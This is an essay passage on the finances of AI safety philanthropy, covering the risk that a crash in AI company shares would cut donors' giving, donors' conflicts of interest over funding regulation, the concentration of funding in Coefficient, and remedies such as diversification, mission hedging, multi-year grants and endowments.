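Chen wrote his questions for a strategy meeting in October 2026 and published them on November 26 with comments from about five people. He asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose around 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that Anthropic's model Claude had estimated the chance at 10 percent, but the commenter would have guessed higher. These estimates are a hunch and a chatbot's answer, so they should not carry much weight.

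Large falls in share prices are fairly common in the AI industry. Shares in Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, fell about 60 percent in 2022, according to *AI stocks could crash*, a 2024 warning to safety donors. It used the price of options on Nvidia's shares to estimate a 15 percent chance that they would fall by more than half within a year. In 2022 Coefficient cut its planned support for GiveWell's recommended charities from $500 million to $350 million, partly because of a milder fall in the value of its main donors' assets.

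Suppose a fund holds $800 million in AI shares and $200 million in cash, and the shares lose 80 percent of their value. The fund is left with $360 million. If it kept spending $100 million a year, the money would last only 3.6 years. If it instead spent a tenth of its assets each year, its annual grants would fall from $100 million to $36 million. With only $400 million in AI shares and the rest in cash, it would have kept $680 million.

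The losses would hit many funders at once, so a charity that lost its main donor could not easily turn to another. How much this matters would depend on the cause of the crash. If models had stopped improving, the danger would be less urgent and donors could slow their giving. One of Chen's commenters suggested that the losses might not matter in that case, because safety funding would be worth much less. But shares could also collapse because cheap competitors took the profits, or because the government shut down one company in favor of another, a case Chen imagined. Developers would then keep producing dangerous models while the money to study them ran out.

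### Grants that could hurt the donor

Even a donor whose shares are doing well may have a financial reason not to fund campaigns for regulation. For example, a donor with $1 billion in AI shares might consider a $1 million grant to a campaign for stricter regulation. If the regulation would cut the value of the shares by 10 percent, and the grant would raise its chance of passing by one percentage point, the expected loss on the shares is $1 million. The grant's total expected cost to the donor is therefore $2 million. For a group holding the founders' whole $112 billion pledge, the expected loss on the shares from the same grant would be $112 million.

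Moving the shares into a nonprofit does not fully solve this. If the share price falls, the charities that were going to receive the money lose instead of the donor. Even an entirely unselfish donor could reason that protecting the share price protects future grants, including grants for AI safety. Stan similarly argues, in discussing the investigators of the Hugging Face breach, that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. An investigation that frightened investors could reduce the money available for later investigations.

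A donor who owns Anthropic shares might also favor a law for financial reasons rather than on its merits, since a law that burdened Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic might raise the value of those shares.

Some critics predict that Anthropic's new donors will pay for technical research and avoid campaigns to stop or slow AI development. It is too early to test this, because most of those donors have not been able to sell their shares. Tallinn is a counterexample among the earlier investors. His priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, all of which could reduce the value of AI companies, and his Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported several advocacy groups. He shows that a donor can resist the incentive to protect his investments, but donors who give in to it would be hard to identify, because donors rarely explain why they decline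 a grant.

### Power without elections

Rob Reich defends foundations as a means of discovery, but he also makes the main democratic objection to them. A foundation has no customers or voters to lose when it makes bad grants, yet it can shape public policy, and taxpayers subsidize it. The donor in the earlier example who gave $1 million to a charity saved $341,250 in tax, so the public paid for about a third of a gift it had no say in.

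Berger told Smith that AI safety groups like Redwood Research clearly would not exist without philanthropy. When a few funders decide which groups of outside experts can exist, they also influence what legislators hear about AI and whom companies can call after an accident.

In *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) dislikes the donors' ideas as well as their power, and complains that the stock market is making "some very weird people very wealthy". Berger's defense of philanthropy also starts from donors' unusual priorities. He thinks philanthropy should support causes that have a strong ethical argument but would neither win a majority vote nor attract paying customers. This is close to Weisbrod's account of nonprofits, in which a minority pays for things the majority won't fund.

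A democracy might want private funders to support unpopular causes, but that doesn't explain why these particular donors should choose the causes. The usual answer is pluralism. If many foundations back different ideas, no single one decides the outcome, and together they keep the state from controlling all research and criticism. Reich also takes this argument seriously.

Private donors can only partly act as a check when funding is concentrated. One large foundation can check the government as long as its money is independent, and it may do this better than ten small ones that cannot afford a long investigation. But checking Coefficient requires other sizable funders. Funding is as concentrated as if there were 2.6 equal funders, so a charity that Coefficient turns down has few others to apply to, and a critic of Coefficient's strategy has even fewer.

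The new money could strengthen or undermine the pluralist defense, depending on how many funders distribute it. Suppose an extra $4 billion a year arrived for AI safety and existing funders gave what they are expected to give in 2026. If Coefficient distributed all the new money, it would control 87 percent of the total. If ten new funders gave $400 million each instead, Coefficient's share would be 17 percent. Smith describes Coefficient as a favorite of Anthropic's executives, which suggests the first outcome. But Pollard quotes Berger as saying he does not expect an "overwhelmingly dominant role".

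### What the remedies cost

Selling AI shares early reduces the crash risk and the conflict of interest, as long as the donor is allowed to sell. If the fund with $1 billion cut its AI holdings from 80 to 40 percent before the crash, it would keep $680 million instead of $360 million. But if AI shares tripled instead, it would have $1.8 billion rather than $2.6 billion.

Donors also have a principled reason to keep AI shares, known as mission hedging. This means owning assets that gain value as a problem gets worse, so that more money is available when it is most needed. If rapid AI progress raises both the danger and the share price, a safety donor might want some AI shares. This works badly when shares crash for reasons unrelated to the danger, and it leaves the conflict of interest in place. A donor who hedges this way could let people with no stake in the shares choose the grants.

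Multi-year grants protect charities from sudden cuts, but they make it harder for the donor to drop a failing project. They can also use up most of a fund that has lost value. If the fund in the example had promised $300 million before the crash, it would have $60 million left for anything new. Nor do multi-year grants protect a charity if the donor becomes unable to pay. When the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the staff of its charitable fund resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its grants. Charities that worry about this should ask for more of the money at the start.

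An endowment goes further by giving a charity its own assets. An evaluator that spends $10 million a year would need about $250 million to cover its costs indefinitely from a 4 percent return. The same money could fund five such evaluators for five years, which donors who expect the dangerous period to be short will usually prefer. A reserve of a few years' spending, held in assets other than AI shares, is a cheaper compromise. Either way, the donor can no longer withdraw the money if the charity's work gets worse, although this is part of the appeal for a group that investigates AI companies.

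Independent grantmakers can choose projects in place of the person who owns the shares. Lightcone Commons does this in part, because its evaluators do not work for the donors. Donors can join easily because they commit nothing in advance and can leave at any time, but this gives grantees little protection if share prices crash. Some of its first money also came from Tallinn and Moskovitz, so it adds new evaluators more than new sources of money. Starting more grantmaking organizations would increase competition for experienced staff, and the new organizations would probably make more mistakes at first.

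Donors from outside AI would add both. If all of the field's $1.75 billion came from funds like the one in the example, and each cut its giving in line with its assets, the total would fall to $630 million after the crash. If outsiders provided a fifth of the original amount and didn't cut their giving, about $850 million would remain. Outside donors would need time to learn the subject, and some would want to fund other AI problems, as the Humanity AI foundations do. Their wealth may also depend on AI more than it appears to. Some Anthropic employees told one of Chen's commenters that an AI slowdown would bring down the whole economy, and ordinary foundations already hold plenty of AI shares.
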